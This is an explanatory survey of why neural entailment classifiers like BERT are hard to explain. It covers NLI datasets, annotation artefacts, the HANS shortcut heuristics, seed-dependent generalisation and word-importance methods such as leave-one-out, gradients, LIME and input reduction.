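# Why neural entailment classifiers are hard to explain, and the explainable alternatives to them

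## What does an entailment classifier do, and what would explain its verdict?

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A system takes a premise as true, judges a hypothesis against it, and returns a label for the relation between the two. Many language applications involve this task. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) gives the example of a program that must answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" from a sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's car factory. The sentence answers the question only if it entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

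The most accurate systems for this task are neural networks, which return a label without a reason. They are called black-box classifiers because they compute the label using learned numerical weights, with no steps a person can read. Some researchers try to explain these networks after training. Others build systems whose steps a person can inspect, though these systems usually have lower accuracy or coverage.

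### The three labels

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) pairs the premise "A blonde woman is walking" with the hypothesis "A person is walking". Anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the hypothesis, so the label is entailment. The reverse does not hold, since a walking person need not be a blonde woman. "Nobody is walking" conflicts with the premise, so its label is contradiction. "A woman is walking to work" is neutral because it may be true, but the premise leaves open where the woman is going. Older tests allowed only a yes or no answer. *XTE* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2020) points out that this groups contradictory and neutral hypotheses together as non-entailment.

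In the field's working definition, a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, takes this wording from earlier work by Ido Dagan and others. Readers may use background knowledge, such as the fact that women are people, but that knowledge alone must not establish the hypothesis.

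Strict entailment requires more. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines it as holding when the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the whole text is true. Some strict entailments are formal, which means they hold whatever the ordinary words mean. For example, "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall", and the entailment would still hold with any other two adjectives. Others are semantic, such as the step from "woman" to "person", which depends on what those two words mean.

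The strict and working definitions each accept some pairs that the other rejects. Under the strict definition, "two plus two is four" follows from any premise, including the one about the walking woman, because it is true in every world. The working definition rules it out because the premise contributes nothing. Conversely, the organisers of the 2005 challenge included a text about a May 1993 shootout that killed a Mexican cardinal, with the hypothesis that he died in 1993. They noticed that he could in theory have survived into 1994, but marked the pair as true anyway. *Stress-Testing* calls this practice "entailment by democracy" and accepts it as reasonable for anyone studying how people use language.

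That looseness matters for explanation because a label can be correct without a proof behind it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from word meaning and grammar, from implied ones, which need a further step such as applying world knowledge. "A person is walking" is explicit. "The woman is awake" would be implied. Most readers would accept it, but she could be sleepwalking, so an accurate explanation would have to include the assumption that people who are walking are usually awake.

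### From two sentences to three probabilities

The standard neural classifier for this task is a fine-tuned encoder, a network trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text and then on labelled pairs. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set this pattern. In the first stage, the network learned to recover the 15% of tokens hidden in each sequence and to tell whether one passage actually followed another. The second stage adjusted all of its weights using the labelled pairs.

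To classify the example of the walking woman with the trained network, a program joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. It splits the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger. That vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the premise or the hypothesis.

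The vectors pass through 12 layers in the smaller version and 24 in the larger. In each layer, an operation called self-attention computes a weighted mixture of information from all positions in the sequence for each token, and further arithmetic turns that mixture into the token's new vector. Because the premise and hypothesis are in the same sequence, information from "woman" in the premise can flow into the vector for "person" in the hypothesis, and vice versa.

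The last step uses only one of the final vectors, the one at the classification marker. Call it C. The network multiplies C by a small table of weights W, with one row for each label, and obtains three scores, z = CWᵀ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

For example, if the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction were 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the probabilities would be about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03, and the program would print "entailment". In the smaller model, W holds 2,304 numbers and the rest of the network holds roughly 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers to raise the probability of the label that people chose, but its objective doesn't include their reasons for choosing it.

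A person can read the input tokens and the output probabilities, but not the reason for the verdict, because the network converts the tokens to vectors and works on those. A human judge who accepts "A person is walking" could point to two facts: a blonde woman is a woman, and a woman is a person. The network may have learned something equivalent, but its design has no specific place for either fact and assigns no meaning to any of the 768 numbers. Publishing the weights does not help, because they are hard to interpret. The 0.93 does not explain the verdict either, since it measures only how strongly the network favours a label.

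The summary vector is also a poor record of the computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same pipeline as a single forward pass and cites evidence that this vector discards useful information carried by other tokens and the intermediate layers.

### Where the labelled pairs come from

Five families of test data recur in the literature, and they differ in who wrote the hypotheses and under what instructions.

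The RTE challenges began in 2005 with 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Annotators designed the pairs to reflect the needs of real applications, for instance by turning a question and its proposed answer into a statement. The organisers discarded about a third of the pairs as disputed or doubtful. By the seventh round, systems instead had to search up to 100 candidate sentences from news articles for those that entailed a given hypothesis.

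SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) contains about 10,000 pairs with the three labels. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. Its sentences are deliberately plain, with regular verb tenses and no idioms, which suits rule-based systems. However, the dataset was built partly automatically, which left some spurious patterns in it.

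The Stanford corpus, SNLI, was the first large enough to train neural networks well. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 online workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs of sentences.

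MultiNLI uses the same method on more varied English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction, and collected 433,000 pairs. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can measure how well a classifier handles genres absent from its training data.

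Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) by having people write hypotheses against a live classifier. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and kept writing hypotheses until the classifier got one wrong or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the classifier. Three rounds against progressively stronger models produced about 169,000 pairs, though the training portion also contains attempts that failed to fool the model.

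When workers must write a false sentence quickly, they fall into habits that leave annotation artefacts, patterns that reveal the label without any inference. The instructions must also define what counts as a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if both describe the same event, which is a natural assumption for captions of a single photograph. An explanation of a contradiction in SNLI therefore depends on a convention that is not stated in either sentence.

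The correct label is itself a majority vote. For about a tenth of SNLI, four more people labelled each pair, and at least three of the five votes had to agree. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three voted neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. An individual vote matched the final label 89% of the time. The best classifier in the results accompanying the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* reached 93.1% in 2021, so on this test networks predict the majority label more reliably than a single annotator does. We cannot tell from the score whether they reach that label by inference.

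### What would count as an explanation

Suppose a network decides that a sentence about a blonde woman walking entails "A person is walking", and a user asks why. One possible answer is that a woman is a person, so a person is walking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. This answer is plausible because almost everyone would accept it, but it is faithful only if the network used the relation between "woman" and "person".

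The network might instead have learned to output "entailment" whenever most words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Three of the four words in "A person is walking" do, so the label is correct and the explanation sounds right. But if the texts are swapped, so that "A person is walking" is the premise and "A blonde woman is walking" is the hypothesis, three of the five words still match and the network would wrongly report an entailment. A user who trusted the first explanation would not expect this error. The faithful explanation, that most of the words match, is less impressive but would have helped the user predict it.

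Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating plausibility and faithfulness as the same property. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, such as those the e-SNLI dataset provides for SNLI pairs. The generator learns what people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the classifier's computation. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind.

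Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation is produced for a model that was not built to give one. For the walking woman, a post-hoc method might delete words one at a time, measure how the probability of entailment changes, and report that "woman" and "person" mattered most. Some post-hoc methods fit a second, simpler model to the network's behaviour and explain that model instead. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for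 Natural Language Processing* that the simpler model and the original may work in completely different ways.

In an inherently interpretable model, readable intermediate steps determine the output. For example, a small rule system could start from "A blonde woman is walking", drop the adjective to get "A woman is walking", find in a dictionary that every woman is a person, and conclude "A person is walking". Without the dictionary entry the derivation would fail, so the conclusion depends on it. The steps are a faithful explanation because the system uses them to reach its output, but they can still be wrong. The same adjective rule would turn "A former teacher is walking" into "A teacher is walking", which doesn't follow. Someone reading the steps can see which rule caused the mistake and correct it.

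The survey by Danilevsky and colleagues uses a looser standard. It counts a method as self-explaining if the explanation uses information that the model emits while making its prediction, which includes attention weights, the mixing proportions inside the encoder. By that standard, 35 of the 50 papers they reviewed offered self-explaining accounts of single predictions, and 11 offered post-hoc ones. They also note that researchers disagree about how much attention explains. A number can come straight from the computation and still explain little about why the model chose the label, so the stricter requirement, that the readable steps determine the output, is more informative.

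Torres-Moreno and colleagues go further in criticising post-hoc methods. They argue that these methods approximate a model's behaviour, and that nobody can independently verify the approximation against the underlying decision process. They are promoting a competing approach, a classifier that computes 17 linguistic features and combines them with a simple formula, and they draw on Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument for models that are interpretable by design. Their objection still has force apart from that interest, because the question of how to test an explanation's faithfulness remains unsettled.

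### Who needs the reasons

Fact-checking fits the task well, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers want from automated tools, found that they expect to replicate and verify a system's process, and want it to explain uncertainty and gaps in the information. The label "neutral" alone for "A woman is walking to work" would not be enough for them. They would also need to know that the evidence shows she is walking but not where she is going, because that tells them what to look for next. A fluent explanation that misreports the process would also be inadequate, because they couldn't use it to replicate what the system did.

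Torres-Moreno and colleagues name law and clinical medicine as further fields where the value of a conclusion depends on how well it withstands an audit. A lawyer who disputes that a contract entails an obligation has to challenge a particular step, such as the reading of one term. A doctor who sees a summary flagged as contradicting a patient's record needs to find the conflicting entry before deciding whether to trust the summary or the record.

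Developers need to know why a classifier made an error in order to repair it, but the people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses had to guess. One passage reported the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis said that another individual "laid waste to" the victim. The classifier answered neutral, but the correct label was entailment. The writer supposed that the classifier had not recognised the idiom. It could equally have missed that an assassination requires a second person. Developers would address the first fault by adding more idioms to the training data and the second by adding examples about what events imply, but they cannot tell from the label "neutral" which fault occurred.

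## Why do accurate classifiers fail on simple sentences?

A classifier's test pairs usually come from the same source as its training pairs. Both sets therefore contain the annotation artefacts that hurried writers leave, and a network that learned them would score well without doing much inference. It could then fail on simple sentences from another source. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found shortcuts of this kind in the leading classifiers. They also found that networks with almost identical test scores could behave very differently on sentences a child would understand.

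### Guessing the label without the premise

One way to look for giveaways is to hide the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, fastText should do no better than always picking the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of SNLI's test pairs, but it was right for 67.0%. On MultiNLI, where the most common label is right for about 35%, fastText reached 53.9% on genres that also appear in the training data and 52.3% on genres that don't.

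Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network reached 69% accuracy on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. Its largest relative gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote on request. It did no better than the baseline on SICK, whose sentences come largely from editing rules.

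Single words account for part of this. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word gives away a label by the share of its occurrences that carry that label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in hypotheses labeled as contradictions, so a classifier could label "Nobody is walking" correctly without reading the premise about a blonde woman. For "sleeping", the share was 88%. SNLI's photo captions mostly describe people doing things, so saying that someone is asleep is an easy way to contradict them.

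Gururangan and colleagues found similar writing habits behind the other labels. Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog", while neutral ones add a detail or a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample answers for a picture of two dogs running through a field included "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, so length is another clue to the label.

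Some of what a hypothesis-only classifier learns is ordinary knowledge. In one of the ten datasets, the network of Poliak and colleagues correctly predicted that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not, which a person could also do without the premise.

These results show that a classifier could use such clues. To test whether the leading networks did, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. They then retrained three leading networks and scored them on each part. The best of the three got 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on MultiNLI's familiar genres, with 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

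The gap supports the paper's conclusion that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. But a network that copied fastText's guesses would score zero on the hard pairs, so one that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise a good deal. It seems to combine the premise with the artefacts, and nobody can tell from the overall score how much it relies on each.

### Three shortcuts based on shared words

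A shortcut can also involve both texts, such as answering "entailment" whenever most words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test for three shortcuts of this type, which they called heuristics.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" gives a reason to expect networks to learn these rules. It counts 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training data that fit the broadest rule, which looks only at shared words, and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 are weak evidence against the rule because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first.

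For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A template might read "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", with the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a classifier couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. When a template needed a verb that can take a particular construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

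The table gives each rule, a pair on which it fails, and the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise and hypothesis where it fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor"; "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
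| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced"; "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran"; "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The same classifier scored 84% on MultiNLI. A network guessing at random on HANS would score about 50% in both columns, so accuracy this far below chance suggests a consistent wrong rule. BERT scored 0% on the simplest case, which required recognizing that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge". Three older networks scored between 1% and 11% in the last column.

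HANS sentences are odd, and some are hard for people too. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 crowd workers who had failed simple control questions, and the remaining 95 scored 76%. Three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes didn't come from treating shared words as a sign of entailment. BERT's mistakes look exactly as they would if they had come from this.

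### A hundred networks with the same score

A single BERT classifier might have failed by chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the smaller BERT on MultiNLI. All started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training pairs. They differed only in the random starting values of the small table that turns the final vector into label scores, and in the random order of the training pairs.

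On MultiNLI's development set, which played no part in training, the 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. All 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. Anyone evaluating them in the usual way would have treated them as interchangeable.

The classifiers' accuracy differed on HANS, most of all on non-entailments where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but not as one continuous sequence. Accuracy on these examples ranged from 5% to 55%, and the table shows it for each construction.

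| Construction | Premise and hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The doctor visited the lawyer"; "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists"; "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors saw the author who the judge advised"; "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 67% | 33% |
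| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge"; "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor"; "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy on the subject-object swap ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Suppose a law firm trained one of these networks, measured 84% on the standard test, and used it to check claims against court reports. Given a report that the tenant sued the landlord and a claim that the landlord sued the tenant, one network might wrongly accept every claim of this kind, while another might reject two thirds of them. The firm could not tell from the 84% score which network it had.

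A rule about shared words and a rule about who did what to whom give the same label on nearly all of MultiNLI's pairs. Training rewards only the labels, so a classifier can learn either rule or a mixture, and a test from the same source can't show which it learned. Accurate classifiers therefore fail unpredictably. To find out which rule a classifier learned, someone has to think of a pair on which the rules give different labels and test it. The alternative is to build a system whose rule people can read.

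Some failures occurred whatever the seed. All 100 networks failed on passives, and most of the subsequence results were uniformly bad. Even the best networks scored only 66% on the swap, which is not far above guessing. The standard score didn't reveal the uniform failures either.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training could end at many different settings of the weights that fit the data equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 networks. Their method starts from the loss, L, a number that measures how badly a network's probabilities match the correct labels. One can picture it as the height of a landscape in which every position is a setting of all the weights. To see whether networks A and B lie in the same valley, they blended the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, in different proportions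 and measured the loss of each blend. The barrier between them is the furthest that the loss rises above a straight line between the two ends:

barrier(A, B) = max over α of { L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)] }, for α between 0 and 1

The networks fell into two clusters, one of 12 and one of 88, when grouped by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. Barriers were low within each cluster, but a region of high loss separated the two. The 12 networks behaved as if word order didn't matter, and averaged 10% on the lexical overlap pairs in the table above, compared with 30% for the other 88.

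The two clusters averaged 83.9% and 84.4% on MultiNLI, a half-point difference that someone who has trained only one network can't detect. The networks in the larger cluster hadn't learned the correct rule either. They were more sensitive to sentence structure and tended to rely on the constituent heuristic instead.

The two kinds of network seem to build similar representations of the sentences and then use them differently. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, using the ten networks that did best on lexical overlap and the ten that did worst. Accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed when the join came early, but when it came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy dropped sharply if one part came from a good network and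 the other from a bad one.

Not all neural networks show this split. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among classifiers built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was pre-trained for longer, and those classifiers did better on lexical overlap.

### Would better data solve the problem?

The networks may fail because of flaws in their training data. McCoy and colleagues' HANS paper gives this some support, since it shows that BERT could represent the right distinctions. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%.

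They then left some constructions out of the added data to test whether BERT would generalize to them. It did for subject-object swaps, scoring 100% although the additions contained none, but not for passives. BERT had previously accepted all valid passives, such as the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". With those left out, the only passives in the added data were non-entailments, so BERT learned a new shortcut and its accuracy on valid passives fell from 100% to 0%.

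Deleting suspicious examples has a similar drawback. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mainly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, where it becomes a clue to those labels. Filtering can also remove examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal.

Other researchers leave the data alone and change the training. In product-of-experts training, the program multiplies the main network's label probabilities for each pair by those of a deliberately biased network, then rescales the products to sum to one. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a biased network that sees only the hypothesis. Suppose this network gives "Nobody is walking" a 0.90 probability of contradiction and 0.05 for each other label, while the untrained main network gives each label a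 third. The combined probability of contradiction is still 0.90. If that label is correct, the loss is only 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main network alone, so training does little to make the main network rely on the clue. If the correct label is neutral, the loss is 3.00, and training pushes the main network strongly toward using other evidence. After training, the main network makes predictions alone.

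The method requires someone to identify the bias first. A partner model that isn't given the premise can't detect that the two texts share words, so this version doesn't directly discourage the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

Collecting new data has had mixed results. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried new instructions for workers and got lower hypothesis-only scores, but warns that the new data may be of lower quality. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) found that involving a linguist brought no gain on any of the reasoning types labelled in ANLI. Replacing the workers with a language model doesn't help either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4 apparently reproduced the workers' habits more strongly.

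ANLI's writers had to fool a live classifier, so they left fewer clues to the label in their hypotheses. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, once with the premise and once without. Including the premise raised accuracy from 51.0% to 71.3% in the first round, but only from 41.5% to 43.0% in the third. They took the small gain as a sign of how hard the later rounds were, since the network trained with premises on the same data scored 86% on MultiNLI. Adversarial collection had made the clues less useful without making the network much better at inference on the new pairs.

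The most encouraging recent case is *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two language models scored 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29% without it, the latter below the 33.3% expected from guessing. This may be a less strict test than the one from 2018, because a general-purpose model can't use a dataset's giveaway words unless it has learned which labels they go with.

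The reply is largely right about where the shortcuts come from, but each repair addresses only a shortcut that someone has already found, and it may introduce another.

### How newer language models perform

Large language models make far fewer of the word-order errors in HANS than BERT classifiers do. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). Ten BERT classifiers trained for comparison averaged 52% and 84%, and answered "entailment" to almost 95% of HANS. Size alone did not produce the improvement. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion weights that performed at chance on HANS until its prompt included worked examples.

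Small models still fail. Gemma 3 1B, with about a billion weights, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), even with worked examples. Amplifying the attention components that track certain grammatical relations raised the score only to 54.9%. Anyone who picks a small model because it is cheap or runs on a local computer can't assume it has improved as much as larger models have.

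A model can also score higher on HANS by relying on a different shortcut. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, which led GPT-4o to answer "non-entailment" more often. This helped on the half of HANS that catches the old shortcuts, where "non-entailment" is the correct answer.

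ANLI has become easier for models too. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Given a few worked examples, the best approached 70% on ANLI's third round and reached 80–90% on some of the other sets. These models and GPT-4o date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the strongest systems can do now.

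Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous sentence pairs. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model was marked wrong on, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one pair, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's label. As scores approach the limit set by human disagreement, a standard test becomes even less useful for finding out what rule a model follows.

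Classifiers can still make errors when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning does not. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) rewrites test sentences in informal language or replaces a word such as "man" with an emoji, and identifies tokenisation as one point of failure. If a classifier's vocabulary has no token for the emoji, the network may receive only a marker for an unknown symbol, so the premise no longer mentions a man when inference begins.

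Plausibility can also mislead a model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked 14 models whether conclusions followed from their premises, then compared the answers with both the validity and the believability of the conclusions. A valid conclusion can be hard to believe. For example, "All birds can swim" and "Sparrows are birds" entail "Sparrows can swim". Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, but five scored below 70%. The answers of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, matched believability 14.5 percentage points more often than validity. Judging by believability would often produce the right label on ordinary sentences, because conclusions that follow from true premises are usually believable too.

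## Can highlighted words or inner activations show why a classifier decided as it did?

McCoy and colleagues exposed the shared-words shortcut by first guessing that it existed and then writing sentences to test for it. A method that showed which words a network relied on would remove much of the guesswork. For example, if a classifier labelled "Nobody is walking" a contradiction and the method highlighted only "Nobody", a developer would immediately suspect an annotation artefact.

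Many post-hoc methods present their results as a heatmap in which darker words have higher importance scores. Some researchers instead build classifiers that must select words before deciding. Others study the network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input.

### Four ways to score a word

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a word and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of word i as

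importance(i) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where x is the input, y is the label the network chose for it, and f is the probability the network gives that label. The table below applies this to the premise "A sleeping man is snoring" and the hypothesis "A man is awake", using invented probabilities.

| Deleted words | Probability of contradiction | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | |
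| "awake" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| "sleeping" | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| "snoring" | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| "sleeping" and "snoring" together | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The high score for "awake" makes sense. The scores for "sleeping" and "snoring" suggest that neither matters, but the verdict no longer holds when both are deleted. Either word is enough to show that the man isn't awake, so deleting only one has little effect. A heatmap built from single deletions would highlight nothing in the premise, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the network was predicting from the hypothesis alone.

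Scoring words one at a time causes a different error when the words interact. Take the premise "The man is not awake" and the hypothesis "The man is asleep", and suppose the probability of entailment is 0.95. Deleting "not" reverses the premise's meaning and might lower the probability to 0.02, while deleting "awake" might lower it to 0.40. The scores, which are the drops in probability, are 0.93 and 0.55. They add up to 1.48, but the probability could fall by at most 0.95, so the scores can't be shares of the verdict. Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, point out that deleting words together can have a very different effect from deleting them singly. Testing every combination is not practical, because their sentence pairs average about 40 tokens, which gives about a trillion combinations.

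Deleting words also leaves broken sentences such as "A sleeping man is". Few sentences like this appear in the training data, so a change in the network's output may partly reflect the odd wording.

A cheaper method uses the gradient, the slope of the probability with respect to each number in a word's vector. If eᵢ is the vector for word i, then

importance(i) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f/∂eᵢ

Gradient-times-input scores estimate how far the classifier's probability would fall if a word's vector shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network score all the words, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate pass for each. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, which is often false in a neural network. Kim and colleagues found that gradient methods often underestimate the importance of "not", even where deleting it would turn an entailment into a contradiction.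 A variant called integrated gradients adds up the slopes at many points along the way, which takes more computation.

LIME fits a simple substitute model to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the network on each shortened version, and fits a linear formula to the resulting probabilities:

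g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps word i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is the word's importance. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit.

LIME works better than leave-one-out on the snoring man example because it deletes words together as well as singly. Suppose it fits the formula to the four versions that keep "awake" and keep or drop each of "sleeping" and "snoring", counting all four equally. The fitted weights are 0.31 for "sleeping" and 0.30 for "snoring", so LIME highlights both words that leave-one-out missed. But the formula also gives the original pair an impossible probability of 1.105. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses this mismatch between a linear formula, which can produce any number, and a probability. Fitting the formula to the network's raw scores would avoid it, but the weights would then no longer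 describe changes in the probability. The formula also has no term for two words acting together, so it can't represent how "not" reverses "awake".

Attention weights take the least extra computation of any score, because the network already computes these mixing proportions. A program only has to highlight the words with the largest weights.

### Hypotheses that shrink to one word

If importance scores identify the words behind a prediction, those words should remain after a program removes the unimportant ones. Feng and colleagues tested this with a procedure called input reduction. The program leaves the premise unchanged and scores each word of the hypothesis by its gradient. It then deletes the lowest-scoring word and repeats the process as long as the predicted label stays the same. To find the shortest possible hypotheses, they also let the program try deleting any of the five lowest-scoring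 words at each step.

One test of input reduction used a recurrent network that was about 86% accurate on SNLI. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", the network predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.977. Input reduction cut the hypothesis from seven words to one, "dancing". The network still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.706, even though the people in the premise are dancing.

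Reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.5 words, and the network's confidence dropped only slightly overall. But crowd workers labelled 76% of entailments correctly from the full hypotheses and 28% from the reduced ones, below the 33% expected from guessing. When Feng and colleagues asked workers to choose between a reduced hypothesis and one cut to the same length at random, the workers showed little preference for the reduced version.

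Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label. That conclusion fits the entailment pairs better than the contradiction or neutral pairs. Accuracy on contradictions fell from 76% to 61%, still well above guessing, and accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, from 55% to 53%. Some of the remaining words may have been informative. For example, the word "sleeping" alone would suggest a contradiction if the premise described someone running.

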